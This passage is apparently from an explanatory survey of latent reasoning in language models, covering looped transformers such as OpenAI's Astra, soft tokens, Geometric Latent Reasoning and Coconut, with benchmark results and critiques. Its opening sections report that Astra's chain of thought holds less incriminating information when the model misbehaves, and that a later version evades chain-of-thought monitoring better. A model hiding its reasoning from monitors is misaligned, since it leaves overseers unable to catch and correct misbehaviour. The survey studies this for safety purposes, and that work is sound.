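Raschka calls looping "just a tiny architectural tweak". He says running a layer again adds computation before the next token, as another ordinary layer would, and does not by itself suppress the written reasoning. A 32-layer model that runs its layers twice should be no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model that runs them once. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* includes a guess that the looped model would be slightly easier to monitor, because sharing weights restricts what it can compute. Developers have made ordinary models deeper for years without anyone treating it as a safety problem. According to Astral Codex Ten, GPT-2 had 48 layers and GPT-3 had 96.

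Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, accepts that knowing the depth is useful but thinks it leaves out the most important facts. Pachocki's statement would also be true of a model with an adjustable number of loops, a "dial" that OpenAI has set low for now. Greenblatt asks whether Astra could run many more loops, and perform better as a result, with little or no further training. He also asks whether its hidden reasoning is already above trend, and whether the design makes it natural to scale up the loops in a future model. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, has warned that OpenAI could increase the looping until the chain of thought is useless for monitoring, according to Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı*, a Turkish summary of a TechCrunch article.

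Raschka's and Greenblatt's arguments are mostly compatible. Raschka seems to be right about a model of a given depth, but Greenblatt is worried about how easily the depth could change. To make an ordinary model ten times deeper, a developer has to train a new one and run the additional layers at every training step. With a looped model, a developer could do most of the training with few loops and increase the number near the end of training or afterwards.

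Published results give Greenblatt only limited support on whether an adjustable loop count would be useful. In the models tested, running more loops than the range used in training gained almost nothing or did harm. Huginn was no more accurate at 1,024 loops than at 32, and the larger Ouro-Thinking lost half its AIME 2025 score when it ran eight passes instead of four. A model trained from the start to benefit from many loops might behave differently, but nobody has published one at anything like Astra's scale.

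OpenAI's own safety tests show that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of earlier models. According to its system card, as quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*, the chain of thought (CoT) contains less incriminating information when the model misbehaves. Understanding AI quotes the card as calling the decrease "substantial". Raschka notes that the decline mostly goes with shorter, less informative reasoning, which has several possible causes. Pachocki had written in September that monitorability was getting worse for reasons that don't depend on architecture. The November study partly supports him, since it found that reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can increase a model's control over what it writes in its CoT. But it also lists architecture among the causes of better reasoning without CoT, so looping may have contributed. Constantin (2026), in *Astra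 appears to think without showing its work*, points out that Pachocki co-wrote a 2025 paper asking developers to report such changes. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which evades CoT monitoring better in some tests, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

Several of the researchers Kahn spoke to or quoted were less worried about Astra than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI doesn't, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard. According to Mynet, The Information also reported that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had discussed the technique. Neither company appears to have confirmed or ruled out using it. A commenter on the *How concerned* post recalls speculation in spring 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos was a looped model, based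 partly on a jump in its score on one graph-search test. A higher test score is even weaker evidence of looping than an anonymous source's claim, because many other changes can raise a score.

### Whether it counts as neuralese

Astral Codex Ten, whose author helped write the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, compares Astra with the "neuralese recurrence" that the scenario predicted. In the scenario, a model repeatedly sends its finished thought back to its first layer as a vector instead of writing it down. A looped transformer does something similar within a single token, but it has to output that token after a fixed number of loops. It then carries forward only the token and the cached results that any transformer keeps.

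*What is neuralese?* (2026) treats Astra as a hybrid of hidden and written reasoning and an obvious intermediate step towards full neuralese. Calling it an intermediate step is a prediction about what companies will do next, which could be correct even if Astra hardly differs from an ordinary model with many layers.

No public forecasting question about neuralese seems to have depended on Astra's release. Safety researcher Fabien Roger proposed the closest thing to a usable criterion, for the question of whether early transformative AI will reason mainly in text. Under his definition, a model relies primarily on text as long as no chain of more than 100,000 serial operations bypasses readable words. He estimated that GPT-3 performs about 400 such operations per token, so it would have to loop 250 times to reach the limit. If Astra had 240 layers, an invented figure, and as many operations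 per layer as the 96-layer GPT-3, it would perform about 1,000 operations per token, or 1% of the limit.

Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, thinks a threshold like this is far too high. He has asked specialists in circuit complexity how much a depth limit restricts what a computation can do, and so far they agree that the limit must be very low to restrict much. He says a depth limit in the hundreds would be "a fake bound". If he is right, Pachocki's factor of two offers little reassurance about Astra, but the depth limit of ordinary models offers little either, since they already run about a hundred layers between one word and the next.

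## Soft tokens: feeding back a weighted mixture of words

A looped model computes for longer before each word, but the word is still all that it feeds back into its first layer. Soft tokens change what the model feeds back. Instead of sampling one word, the model averages the embeddings of all the candidates, weighted by their probabilities:

- e_next = Σₖ pₖ eₖ

Here pₖ is the probability of word k and eₖ is its embedding. Suppose a model is partway through a word problem and has three candidates for the next word. Real embeddings contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic.

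| Word | Probability | Embedding | Probability × embedding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| add | 0.5 | (2, 0) | (1.0, 0) |
| double | 0.3 | (0, 2) | (0, 0.6) |
| halve | 0.2 | (4, 4) | (0.8, 0.8) |
| Soft token (sum) | | | (1.8, 1.4) |

If the model samples "add", the next step receives (2, 0). It would receive the same vector if "add" had a probability of 0.9, so sampling discards the alternatives and the model's confidence. The soft token keeps some of this information. If the probabilities were 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, it would change from (1.8, 1.4) to (2.0, 0.3).

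With only three words, someone could work backwards from (1.8, 1.4) to the exact probabilities, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 words, many sets of probabilities produce the same vector. The mixture therefore loses information too. Sampling also loses less than the example suggests, because attention can still read the cached results.

A soft token always lies within the region that the word embeddings enclose. According to *SofT-GRPO* (2025), this is why language models can process soft tokens without extra training.

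### Soft Thinking: mixtures without training

*Soft Thinking* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) tried soft tokens on three existing reasoning models without changing their weights. The model reasons in soft tokens, each a mixture of the 10 or 15 most likely words, until the most likely token is the marker that ends its reasoning. It then writes its answer in ordinary words.

After a long run of soft tokens, a model that was not trained on them may start repeating itself. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a rule called Cold Stop, which ends the reasoning once the model has given one next token a very high probability for a set number of steps in a row.

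The table gives average accuracy in percent, with the average number of tokens in brackets. The mathematics average covers MATH-500, AIME 2024, GSM8K and GPQA-Diamond, although GPQA-Diamond consists of science questions. The coding average covers HumanEval, MBPP and LiveCodeBench.

| Model | Mathematics, written CoT | Mathematics, Soft Thinking | Coding, written CoT | Coding, Soft Thinking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
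| QwQ-32B | 83.8 (6,472) | 86.3 (5,719) | 85.7 (4,899) | 86.2 (4,110) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 81.3 (4,995) | 83.0 (3,875) | 83.2 (4,744) | 84.1 (3,834) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 81.3 (4,486) | 82.4 (3,683) | 83.1 (4,472) | 83.8 (3,741) |

These long written-CoT baselines are much harder to beat than short CoT. Soft Thinking scored higher on all six averages with 12 to 22% fewer tokens. But the token counts cover only correct answers, so they leave out any failed attempt that repeated itself until it hit the limit.

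The accuracy gains are small, and chance could explain much of them. About two-thirds of each model's mathematics gain comes from AIME 2024, where Soft Thinking solved one or two more of the 30 problems. Its AIME scores look like single runs, while the written-CoT scores average 16 samples per problem. Zhang and colleagues also tried four confidence thresholds and four waiting times for Cold Stop, and reported the best combination. Picking the best of 16 noisy scores tends to inflate the result, and the written-CoT baseline got no similar tuning.

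Cold Stop itself made a large difference for QwQ-32B:

| QwQ-32B | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written CoT | 76.9 | 62.0 |
| Soft tokens without Cold Stop | 73.3 | 57.0 |
| Soft tokens with Cold Stop | 83.3 | 62.7 |
| Unweighted average of the top five words | 6.7 | 7.5 |
| Hidden state fed back, no training | 0 | 0 |

Without the stopping rule, soft tokens did worse than written CoT on both tests. Zhang and colleagues did not try the stopping rule on written CoT, so it isn't clear how much the mixtures contributed. The bottom rows show that the weights matter, and that an untrained model cannot use its raw hidden state as input, which is why Coconut needs training.

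### The most likely word takes over

In *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) ran Zhang and colleagues' software on three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, apparently without Cold Stop. The table gives average accuracy on eight mathematics, science and coding benchmarks, recalculated from the individual scores because three of the averages printed in the paper don't match their rows.

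| Model | Written CoT | Plain soft tokens | Soft tokens with Gumbel noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 78.5 | 71.5 | 79.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 82.4 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 83.0 | 79.2 | 84.6 |

Plain soft tokens scored two to seven points below written CoT on all three models. This contradicts Zhang and colleagues' results less than it seems to. On LiveCodeBench, QwQ-32B with plain soft tokens scored 57.7% in this test and 57.0% in their own test without Cold Stop.

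To find out why, Wu and colleagues recorded nearly a million reasoning steps from QwQ-32B on AIME problems. At each step they compared the model's next prediction after three inputs: the soft token, its most likely word alone, and its second most likely word alone. The soft token usually led to almost the same prediction as the most likely word, while the second most likely word often led to a completely different one. In the earlier example, a model that received (1.8, 1.4) would mostly carry on as if it had written "add".

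They also built mixtures with 60% of one word and 40% of another, and read the hidden states with the logit lens. In the first two or three layers, likely continuations of both words became more prominent. In later layers, continuations of the 60% word dominated and those of the 40% word faded.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that soft tokens let existing models explore several lines of reasoning at once. The dominance of the most likely word also reinforces itself. If that word dominates at every step, the chain comes close to greedy decoding, in which a model always writes its most likely word, often producing generic and repetitive text. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B averaged 71.6% with greedy decoding, almost exactly its score with plain soft tokens. The other words have some influence, since the soft chains gradually drifted away from the greedy ones.

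Wu and colleagues then added randomness with a method called Gumbel-Softmax. It draws a random number gₖ for each word, adds it to the logarithm of the word's probability, and converts the results into new weights:

- wₖ = exp((log pₖ + gₖ) / τ) / Σⱼ exp((log pⱼ + gⱼ) / τ)

The temperature τ controls how evenly the method spreads the weights. With τ = 0.5, the value Wu and colleagues used, and random draws of 0.1, 1.2 and −0.3, the weights for "add", "double" and "halve" change from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.23, 0.75 and 0.02, so "double" now has the largest weight. Over many draws, each word gets the largest weight exactly as often as ordinary sampling would choose it. The method therefore restores the variety of sampling while keeping a little of the other words in the mixture.

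With this noise, soft tokens beat written CoT by 1.1 to 1.6 points on average. Wu and colleagues give no error bars, and they chose the temperature after trying seven values. On QwQ-32B, about half the gain comes from ten extra correct answers among the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond. All three models improved, which is mildly encouraging, but that isn't enough to show that the gain would appear again if the experiment were repeated.

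### Training soft tokens by reinforcement learning

Training a model without mixtures does not teach it to use the less likely words in them. Reinforcement learning could, but it needs varied attempts at the same problem so that it can reinforce the better ones. According to *Multiplex Thinking* (2026), plain soft tokens prevent this variation because they are deterministic, which means the same problem always produces the same chain.

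Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*, solved this by adding random noise to each soft token:

- ẽ = Σₖ pₖ eₖ + σ × noise

σ is a third of the embeddings' typical size. For each problem, the model makes 32 attempts with different noise, and each attempt gets a reward that depends mainly on whether its final answer is correct. Training moves the model's mixture at each step towards an attempt's noisy vector if that attempt's reward is above the average of the other 31, and away from it if the reward is below.

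In the example, noise might turn (1.8, 1.4) into (1.5, 1.7). If that attempt succeeds, the model learns to produce a mixture closer to (1.5, 1.7), with more weight on "double" and less on "add". Unlike in Coconut, which used only six latent steps, training doesn't have to work backwards through the entire chain. Butt and colleagues trained on chains of up to 512 soft tokens and didn't need written solutions for the model to imitate.

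They compared this with ordinary reinforcement learning on written CoT. They also tried "fuzzy" tokens, which put almost all the weight on the most likely word and then add the same noise. The table shows MATH-500 results when every model answers with ordinary written CoT. Pass@1 is accuracy with greedy decoding, and pass@32 is the share of problems the model solves at least once in 32 samples. The ± figures are standard deviations over three training runs.

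| Model and training data | Training method | Pass@1 | Pass@32 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MATH | None | 38.0 | 82.0 |
| | Ordinary tokens | 49.1 ± 1.7 | 78.7 ± 0.9 |
| | Fuzzy tokens | 48.5 ± 0.3 | 81.5 ± 0.7 |
| | Soft tokens | 44.5 ± 0.6 | 82.2 ± 1.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, MATH | None | 29.0 | 81.0 |
| | Ordinary tokens | 59.0 ± 1.7 | 83.6 ± 1.0 |
| | Fuzzy tokens | 58.1 ± 0.9 | 84.4 ± 0.2 |
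| | Soft tokens | 54.7 ± 0.3 | 84.4 ± 0.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | None | 44.4 | 79.8 |
| | Ordinary tokens | 20.2 ± 0.8 | 45.4 ± 3.2 |
| | Fuzzy tokens | 44.6 ± 2.1 | 83.1 ± 0.9 |
| | Soft tokens | 44.7 ± 2.3 | 83.9 ± 1.1 |

Butt and colleagues conclude that soft training matches ordinary training at pass@1 and beats it at pass@32. The pass@1 conclusion is too favorable to soft tokens, which trail ordinary training by more than four points on both models trained on MATH, but it holds for fuzzy tokens.

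At pass@32, soft training has a 3.5-point advantage on the smaller Llama model, more than twice either standard deviation. Its advantage on Qwen is 0.8 points, within the variation between runs, and on the harder OlympiadBench the soft-trained Qwen model is 2.6 points behind. Three runs per method is a small sample for estimating that variation.

Comparison with the untrained models helps explain the pass@32 results. Ordinary reinforcement learning made the smaller Llama model more accurate on a single try but reduced the share of problems it could solve in 32 tries. Soft training left that share about the same, so most of its advantage at pass@32 comes from avoiding the loss. The larger Llama model is an extreme case, since ordinary training on GSM8K more than halved its MATH-500 accuracy. Soft training also better preserved the probabilities that the models gave to correct answers on unrelated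 tests.

Noise probably accounts for more of this than mixing does. Fuzzy tokens contain almost no mixture, yet they preserved pass@32 nearly as well as soft tokens and usually scored higher at pass@1.

Soft tokens generally gave no benefit at test time, even for models trained on them. The soft-trained Llama 3B model scored 43.2% on MATH-500 when it reasoned in soft tokens and 44.5% when it wrote words. Soft tokens worked best here when they were used in training and then switched off. The finished model writes an ordinary, readable CoT, so this method may improve how CoT models are trained, but it doesn't support replacing CoT. *Learning to Reason with Mixture of Tokens* (2025), published at about the same time, also uses mixtures mainly in training and ordinary words at test time.

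*SofT-GRPO* combines reinforcement learning with Gumbel noise and claims to outperform training on ordinary tokens. It also reports that reasoning can still degrade or become repetitive when the model receives soft tokens unlike those it was trained on.

### Geometric Latent Reasoning: moving between words

Kumar, Kaloga and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Latent Reasoning Induces Shorter Generations in LLMs*, also feed back vectors from the space of word embeddings, but the vectors don't have to be mixtures. A small added layer, g, reads the hidden state h and predicts how far to move from the current vector:

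- eᵢ = eᵢ₋₁ + g(hᵢ₋₁)

The layer learns from written solutions. If a solution goes from "add" at (2, 0) to "double" at (0, 2), the correct movement is (−2, 2). At test time the model makes a fixed number of these movements, often ten, then writes the rest of its reasoning and its answer in words. It switches to words only once, whereas Hybrid Reasoning Agents alternate between latent and written steps.

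Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 models on 10,000 long written solutions, either as ordinary CoT or with their method. They then limited the total number of steps, counting latent steps and written tokens equally. These are the accuracies for the 1.7-billion-parameter model:

| Benchmark | Step limit | Written CoT | Soft Thinking | Geometric Latent Reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
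| GSM8K | 512 | 17.2 | 17.9 | 70.4 |
| GSM8K | 1,024 | 65.7 | 66.4 | 71.4 |
| MATH-500 | 1,024 | 9.6 | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| MATH-500 | 2,048 | 44.2 | 50.0 | 54.4 |

With limits of 2,048 steps on GSM8K and 4,096 on MATH-500, written CoT caught up with soft tokens and often outperformed them. Soft tokens still cut the median correct solution to a MATH-500 problem from 1,876 steps to 334, and the median time per problem from 45.7 seconds to 8.6.

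The large leads come from limits that cut the baseline off before it reaches an answer. No baseline in these comparisons had learned to write briefly. For Qwen3-8B, Geometric Latent Reasoning scored 67.8% on MATH-500 within 2,048 steps, while written CoT scored 47.2%. But Ramji and colleagues tested an unmodified Qwen3-8B that scored 82.4% with about 1,200 tokens on average. The two test set-ups differ, but their baseline looks much stronger than the one Kumar and colleagues chose.

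It's also uncertain how much reasoning happens in the latent steps. In two published examples, with 50 and 80 latent steps, the model goes on to write out the whole calculation in words. Kumar and colleagues tested the role of the movements on 300 problems, always with ten latent steps:

| Latent steps | Accuracy | Median total steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learned movements | 72.3% | 184 |
| No movement | 76.0% | 948 |
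| Random movements of matching size | 53.0% | 316 |

The learned directions matter, because replacing them with random ones lowered accuracy by 19 points. But random directions also cut the length by two-thirds, so part of the shortening may come from giving the model unfamiliar vectors. Moving in the learned directions did not make the model more accurate than not moving at all, although the 3.7-point difference is within the margin of error.

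Kumar and colleagues estimate how much the scores would vary with a different set of problems, but not how much they would vary between training runs, because each estimate uses a single trained model per method. On MATH-500 with a limit of 512 steps, the lead over written CoT is 44 points, far more than a different training run could plausibly produce, but written CoT scores zero there because it runs out of steps. The 5.7-point lead on GSM8K with 1,024 steps is a fairer comparison, and another training run could change it noticeably.

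## Coconut: feeding the hidden state back as the next input

Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", feeds the model's final hidden state back as the next input, so its inputs aren't confined to the region enclosed by the word embeddings, as soft tokens are. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, Meta, December 2024) introduced the method, which became the usual reference point for research on hidden-state feedback. Coconut beat written CoT by almost 20 points on a logic test but lost to it by almost 9 on GSM8K. The paper's own control experiments suggest that the latent vectors contributed little to the logic result, which weakens it as evidence for latent reasoning.

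### Latent mode

A Coconut model switches between two modes, which differ only in what it feeds back:

- language mode: next input = e(x), the embedding of the word x that the model has just picked
- latent mode: next input = h, the final hidden state at the current position

The swap is possible because h and e(x) have the same length. In GPT-2, the small 2019 model Hao and colleagues used for their main experiments, that length is 768 numbers. They take h after the model's last normalization layer, so its numbers don't get too large. One marker token opens latent mode and another closes it. A small classifier that chose when to stop worked about as well as a fixed number of latent steps, so they fixed the number, usually at six. GPT-2 has 12 layers, so with six latent steps the computation passes through 7 × 12 = 84 layers before the first word of the answer, compared with 12 when the model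 answers immediately.

A model needs training to use its hidden state as its next input, as QwQ-32B's zero scores showed, but there are no correct hidden states to use as training targets.

### Replacing the written steps in stages

Hao and colleagues adapted their solution from implicit CoT (iCoT), which Deng, Choi and Shieber published earlier in 2024. iCoT is the stepwise internalization method that Ramji and colleagues compared with their invented tokens. During training, it removes tokens from the beginning of the written solutions until only the answer is left, so the trained model answers immediately.

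Coconut's curriculum also removes the earliest written steps first, but replaces them with latent steps. Stage k replaces the first k written steps with k × c latent steps, where c is 2 for mathematics. In one GSM8K problem, John cuts his grass to 2 inches whenever it reaches 4. The grass grows half an inch a month and each cut costs $100, and the task is to find how much he pays per year.

| Stage | Latent steps | Text the model learns to write |
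| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial | 0 | 4 − 2 = 2; 2 / 0.5 = 4; 12 / 4 = 3; 100 × 3 = 300; answer 300 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 / 0.5 = 4; 12 / 4 = 3; 100 × 3 = 300; answer 300 |
| 2 | 4 | 12 / 4 = 3; 100 × 3 = 300; answer 300 |
| 3 | 6 | 100 × 3 = 300; answer 300 |
| Final | 6 | answer 300 |

The training loss covers only the text in the last column, so the first two vectors don't have to represent "4 − 2 = 2" as long as they help the model predict that text. Hao and colleagues see this as an advantage, since the model may find a better representation than the words. But the model can also ignore the vectors if it can predict the text from the question alone. Later methods such as CODI and SIM-CoT train the latent steps more directly.

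Training with n latent steps takes n + 1 sequential passes through the model. With six steps, the first pass reads the question and produces the first vector, and each of the next five uses the previous vector as input to produce another. A seventh pass processes the remaining text in parallel and computes the loss. Caching avoids repeated arithmetic, but each pass still has to wait for the one before it. Backpropagation can run through all seven passes because latent mode never samples a word, which would interrupt the calculation. Training on written CoT takes only one pass, whatever its length. Seven passes are practical, but a latent chain as long as a modern reasoning trace would need thousands.

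### Results on GPT-2

Hao and colleagues tested Coconut on GSM8K and two sets of logic puzzles about invented categories. In ProntoQA, an existing benchmark, the model reads statements such as "each yumpus is a lorpus" and judges whether a conclusion is true or false. Hao's team created the other set, ProsQA, to require more planning. The model must decide which of two categories someone belongs to, and there are more lines of inference that don't reach the answer.

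The table gives accuracy in percent, with the average number of generated tokens in brackets. Coconut's counts include its six latent steps, but the counts for pause tokens exclude the pauses. The iCoT score on GSM8K comes from Deng and colleagues' own work.

| Method | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written CoT | 42.9 (25.0) | 98.8 (92.5) | 77.5 (49.4) |
| No CoT | 16.5 (2.2) | 93.8 (3.0) | 76.7 (8.2) |
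| iCoT | 30.0 (2.2) | 99.8 (3.0) | 98.2 (8.2) |
| Pause tokens, no curriculum | 16.4 (2.2) | 77.7 (3.0) | 75.9 (8.2) |
| Coconut | 34.1 (8.2) | 99.8 (9.0) | 97.0 (14.2) |
| Coconut without the curriculum | 14.4 (8.2) | 52.4 (9.0) | 76.1 (14.2) |
| Curriculum with nothing in place of the removed steps | 21.6 (2.3) | 99.9 (3.0) | 95.5 (8.2) |
| Curriculum with pause tokens in their place | 24.1 (2.2) | 100.0 (3.0) | 96.6 (8.2) |

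Coconut scores 8.8 points lower than written CoT on GSM8K, one point higher on ProntoQA, where both are nearly perfect, and 19.5 points higher on ProsQA. Its GSM8K score is still more than twice that of the model with no CoT. These figures seem reliable, since *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) repeated the experiments and got within 1.2 points of every original score for CoT and Coconut.

Coconut is also faster than written CoT, taking 0.09 seconds per GSM8K problem on one A100 graphics card, compared with 0.26. It therefore reached about 80% of CoT's accuracy in about a third of the time. To test whether CoT could be shortened instead, Hao and colleagues trained models to skip the first one, two, three or all of the written steps. Accuracy fell quickly, and Coconut did better at similar lengths. Coconut is thus more efficient than short CoT, but current reasoning models surpassed its level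 of accuracy long ago.

Coconut beat CoT on ProsQA, but the CoT baseline there is weak in a different way, because writing out the steps barely improved accuracy. Every question has two options, so guessing would score 50%. The model without CoT scores 76.7%, and CoT adds less than a point.

### Several branches in one vector

An average ProsQA puzzle has 23 people and categories, connected by 36 statements, and the shortest route to the answer takes 3.8 steps. One puzzle asks whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus. These are the statements that matter:

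- Tom is a terpus and a dumpus.
- Every terpus is a fompus, a gerpus, a brimpus and a lorpus.
- Every gerpus is a brimpus and a lorpus.
- Every fompus is a yerpus.
- Every brimpus is a lempus.

A model that writes out its solution starts with "Tom is a terpus" and must then pick one of four categories before looking further ahead. Brimpus leads straight to lempus, and gerpus gets there a step later. Fompus leads to yerpus and stops, and lorpus leads nowhere. In one published example, the CoT model reached a dead end and then made up a statement to get out of it.

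A vector can hold all four categories as a sum of their embeddings. In the ideal case, each latent step adds everything one statement further away:

| Latent steps | Newly reached | Total reached | Weight of each in the vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Tom | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | terpus, dumpus | 3 | 1/√3 = 0.58 |
| 2 | fompus, gerpus, brimpus, lorpus | 7 | 1/√7 = 0.38 |
| 3 | yerpus, lempus | 9 | 1/√9 = 0.33 |

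After three steps, the vector contains lempus but not scrompus, which answers the question. Researchers call such a sum a superposition. Expanding every branch one step at a time is breadth-first search.

Hao and colleagues looked for this pattern by interrupting their model after one or two latent steps and having it continue in words. In one puzzle, the model's most likely category after one step had a probability of 0.33. After two steps, it gave 0.87 to a category on a different branch. They concluded that the model keeps several branches open and narrows them down as it gets closer to the end and can judge them more accurately.

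A model can also do breadth-first search in text, though. It could write "fompus, gerpus, brimpus, lorpus" and expand all four, or it could go back after a dead end. The CoT model here had trained only on direct routes to the answer, so it had no examples of either. A long-CoT model that explores and backtracks would be a much stronger baseline on this task.

### What the superposition theorem proves

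Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, proved that a transformer with only two layers can carry out the search in the table. Their problem is a directed graph with a starting node and two candidate destinations, exactly one of which the start can reach. The theorem makes several assumptions:

- Each node is a single token, and the token embeddings are unit vectors at right angles to one another, so the model can separate any sum into its parts.
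- The width of the hidden state grows in proportion to the vocabulary.
- The input, including the latent steps, stays below a fixed maximum length.

Under these assumptions, one setting of the weights works for every graph up to the maximum size. After c latent steps, the vector is

- t_c = (1/√|V_c|) Σ u_v, summed over all nodes v in V_c

where V_c is the set of nodes within c steps of the start and u_v is the embedding of node v. The first layer copies the start and end node of each connection onto a marker token for that connection. In the second layer, the current vector attends to every connection whose start node it already contains, and adds the end nodes. A feed-forward network then removes noise and makes the weights equal. To answer, the model checks which candidate is in the vector. In Tom's puzzle, lempus has a weight of 0.33 and scrompus has zero.

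Latent reasoning needs D steps, where D is the graph's diameter, the longest distance between any two connected nodes. The best known construction for written CoT in a transformer of fixed depth needs on the order of n² steps for n nodes. However, Zhu and colleagues did not prove that written CoT needs more than D steps, and they list such a proof as future work. Ouro's developers pointed out that looped layers may need fewer sequential steps than either.

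The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, not that a language model will learn them. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens but only 768 dimensions, so its embeddings can't all be at right angles to one another. It also splits a name like "lempus" into several tokens. Zhu and colleagues note that almost perpendicular vectors could fit into fewer dimensions.

They also trained two-layer models from scratch on ProsQA puzzles with three or four steps, giving each node its own token. Coconut was nearly perfect, while the CoT and no-CoT models both scored about 75%. A 12-layer CoT model reached 83%. The latent vectors did resemble sums of reachable nodes, with extra weight on the newest ones and on the correct route. The same pattern appeared when training rewarded the model for naming any newly reached node instead of the correct one. A follow-up paper, *Emergence of Superposition* (2025), gives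 a theory of how training produces this pattern in a simplified two-layer transformer.

Pretrained models seem to behave differently. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) found signs of superposition only in models trained from scratch for the task. In a fine-tuned GPT-2, the final answer already dominated at the first latent step, with no sign of a search moving outwards. The paper's results do support the theorem's emphasis on width. Among models trained from scratch with about 15 million parameters, one with two layers and 768 dimensions scored 96.0% on ProsQA, while one with 12 layers and 320 dimensions scored 72.4%.

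### How much the curriculum contributes

The last two rows of the GPT-2 results are for models trained with Coconut's curriculum but without its latent vectors. On ProsQA, Coconut scores 20.3 points higher than no CoT. Models trained with only the curriculum gain 18.8 points when nothing replaces the removed reasoning steps and 19.9 when pause tokens replace them. The 0.4-point difference between pause tokens and Coconut is smaller than the variation between runs. iCoT, which also has no latent steps, scores slightly higher than Coconut.

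So the gain over written CoT on ProsQA came from the curriculum. A plausible reason is that removing the first steps forces the model to predict a later step directly, which teaches it to look ahead. The routes are also short enough that GPT-2 may be able to find them within its 12 layers. Hao and colleagues suggest that computational capacity may not be the bottleneck on the two logic tests.

Later work supports this. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) tracked Coconut's training on ProsQA and found that its answers became less dependent on the latent vectors during the middle stages, even as accuracy rose. According to *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026), reusing data from earlier stages and rewarding only the next step early in training can make the model rely on its latent vectors.

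The vectors matter more on GSM8K, where Coconut scores 17.6 points higher than no CoT. The curriculum alone adds 5.1 points, pause tokens add another 2.5, and replacing the pauses with fed-back hidden states adds 10. The pause-token and hidden-state versions use the same curriculum and the same number of extra positions, so the 10-point difference is good evidence that the feedback helps with arithmetic. However, iCoT reaches 30.0% without latent steps. Its schedule removes one token at a time, which Hao and colleagues think makes training easier. The vectors may therefore add closer to four points than ten over the best curriculum available.

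The feedback is useful only with the curriculum, so their contributions can't simply be added together. When Hao and colleagues trained Coconut directly on the final stage, it scored below the no-CoT model on all three tests, and close to guessing on ProntoQA.

### Larger models

Hao and colleagues also tried Coconut on two Llama models, with one latent step for each written step. On GSM8K, it raised the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 26.0% without CoT to 31.7%, and the 8-billion-parameter model's from 42.2% to 43.6%. These gains are much smaller than GPT-2's, and the comparison doesn't include written CoT. Hao and colleagues suggest that larger models have had so much training on language that switching to latent reasoning is harder for them. The Llama models also got only one epoch of training at each stage after the first, compared with three for GPT-2, which may partly explain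 the smaller gains.

Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, ran the missing comparison on GPT-2 and on Llama 3.2 1B:

| Test | Model | Written CoT | Coconut | Same curriculum with pause tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | GPT-2 | 41.9 | 35.7 | 26.4 |
| GSM8K | Llama 3.2 1B | 53.3 | 33.2 | 26.8 |
| ProsQA | GPT-2 | 79.0 | 98.0 | 95.4 |
| ProsQA | Llama 3.2 1B | 96.8 | 99.6 | 99.8 |

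Written CoT does better relative to Coconut with the larger model on both tests. CoT's lead on GSM8K grows from 6 points to 20, because only CoT improves with the better model. Coconut's lead on ProsQA shrinks from 19 points to 3. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found the same trend on ProsQA within the SmolLM2 family, where Coconut led by 21 points at 135 million parameters, 14 at 360 million and less than 2 at 1.7 billion. So slightly larger models can solve ProsQA, the one task on which Coconut clearly beat CoT, with written reasoning.

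Coconut on Llama did much better on GSM8K when Aswal and colleagues mixed examples from other stages into the curriculum. It scored 51.7%, almost level with CoT, but still scored 49.4% when they removed the latent steps. The mixture keeps written solutions in the training data, so the model may have continued to write its steps out. The GPT-2 results are consistent with that, since removing the latent steps raised the score from 30.8% to 39.1%. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested Coconut on models up to Qwen3-4B and found that blanking out a single latent step changed fewer answers in stronger models.

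Longer latent chains haven't helped much either. Hao and colleagues found that accuracy on GSM8K rose as they increased the number of latent steps per written step from zero to two, then dipped slightly at three, when the training loss spiked. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) increased the total number of latent steps from 6 to 21, apparently on the same kind of problem. Accuracy stayed between 31% and 34%, while Coconut's speed advantage fell from 3.1 times to 1.4 times.

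Written CoT can also use extra computation by sampling several solutions and having a second model choose the best. *Towards Inference-time Scaling for Continuous Space Reasoning* (2025) tried this with Coconut and concluded that making it work will require new training methods that make the latent vectors differ more clearly from one another.

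## CODI, SIM-CoT and MUX: latent steps trained from written reasoning

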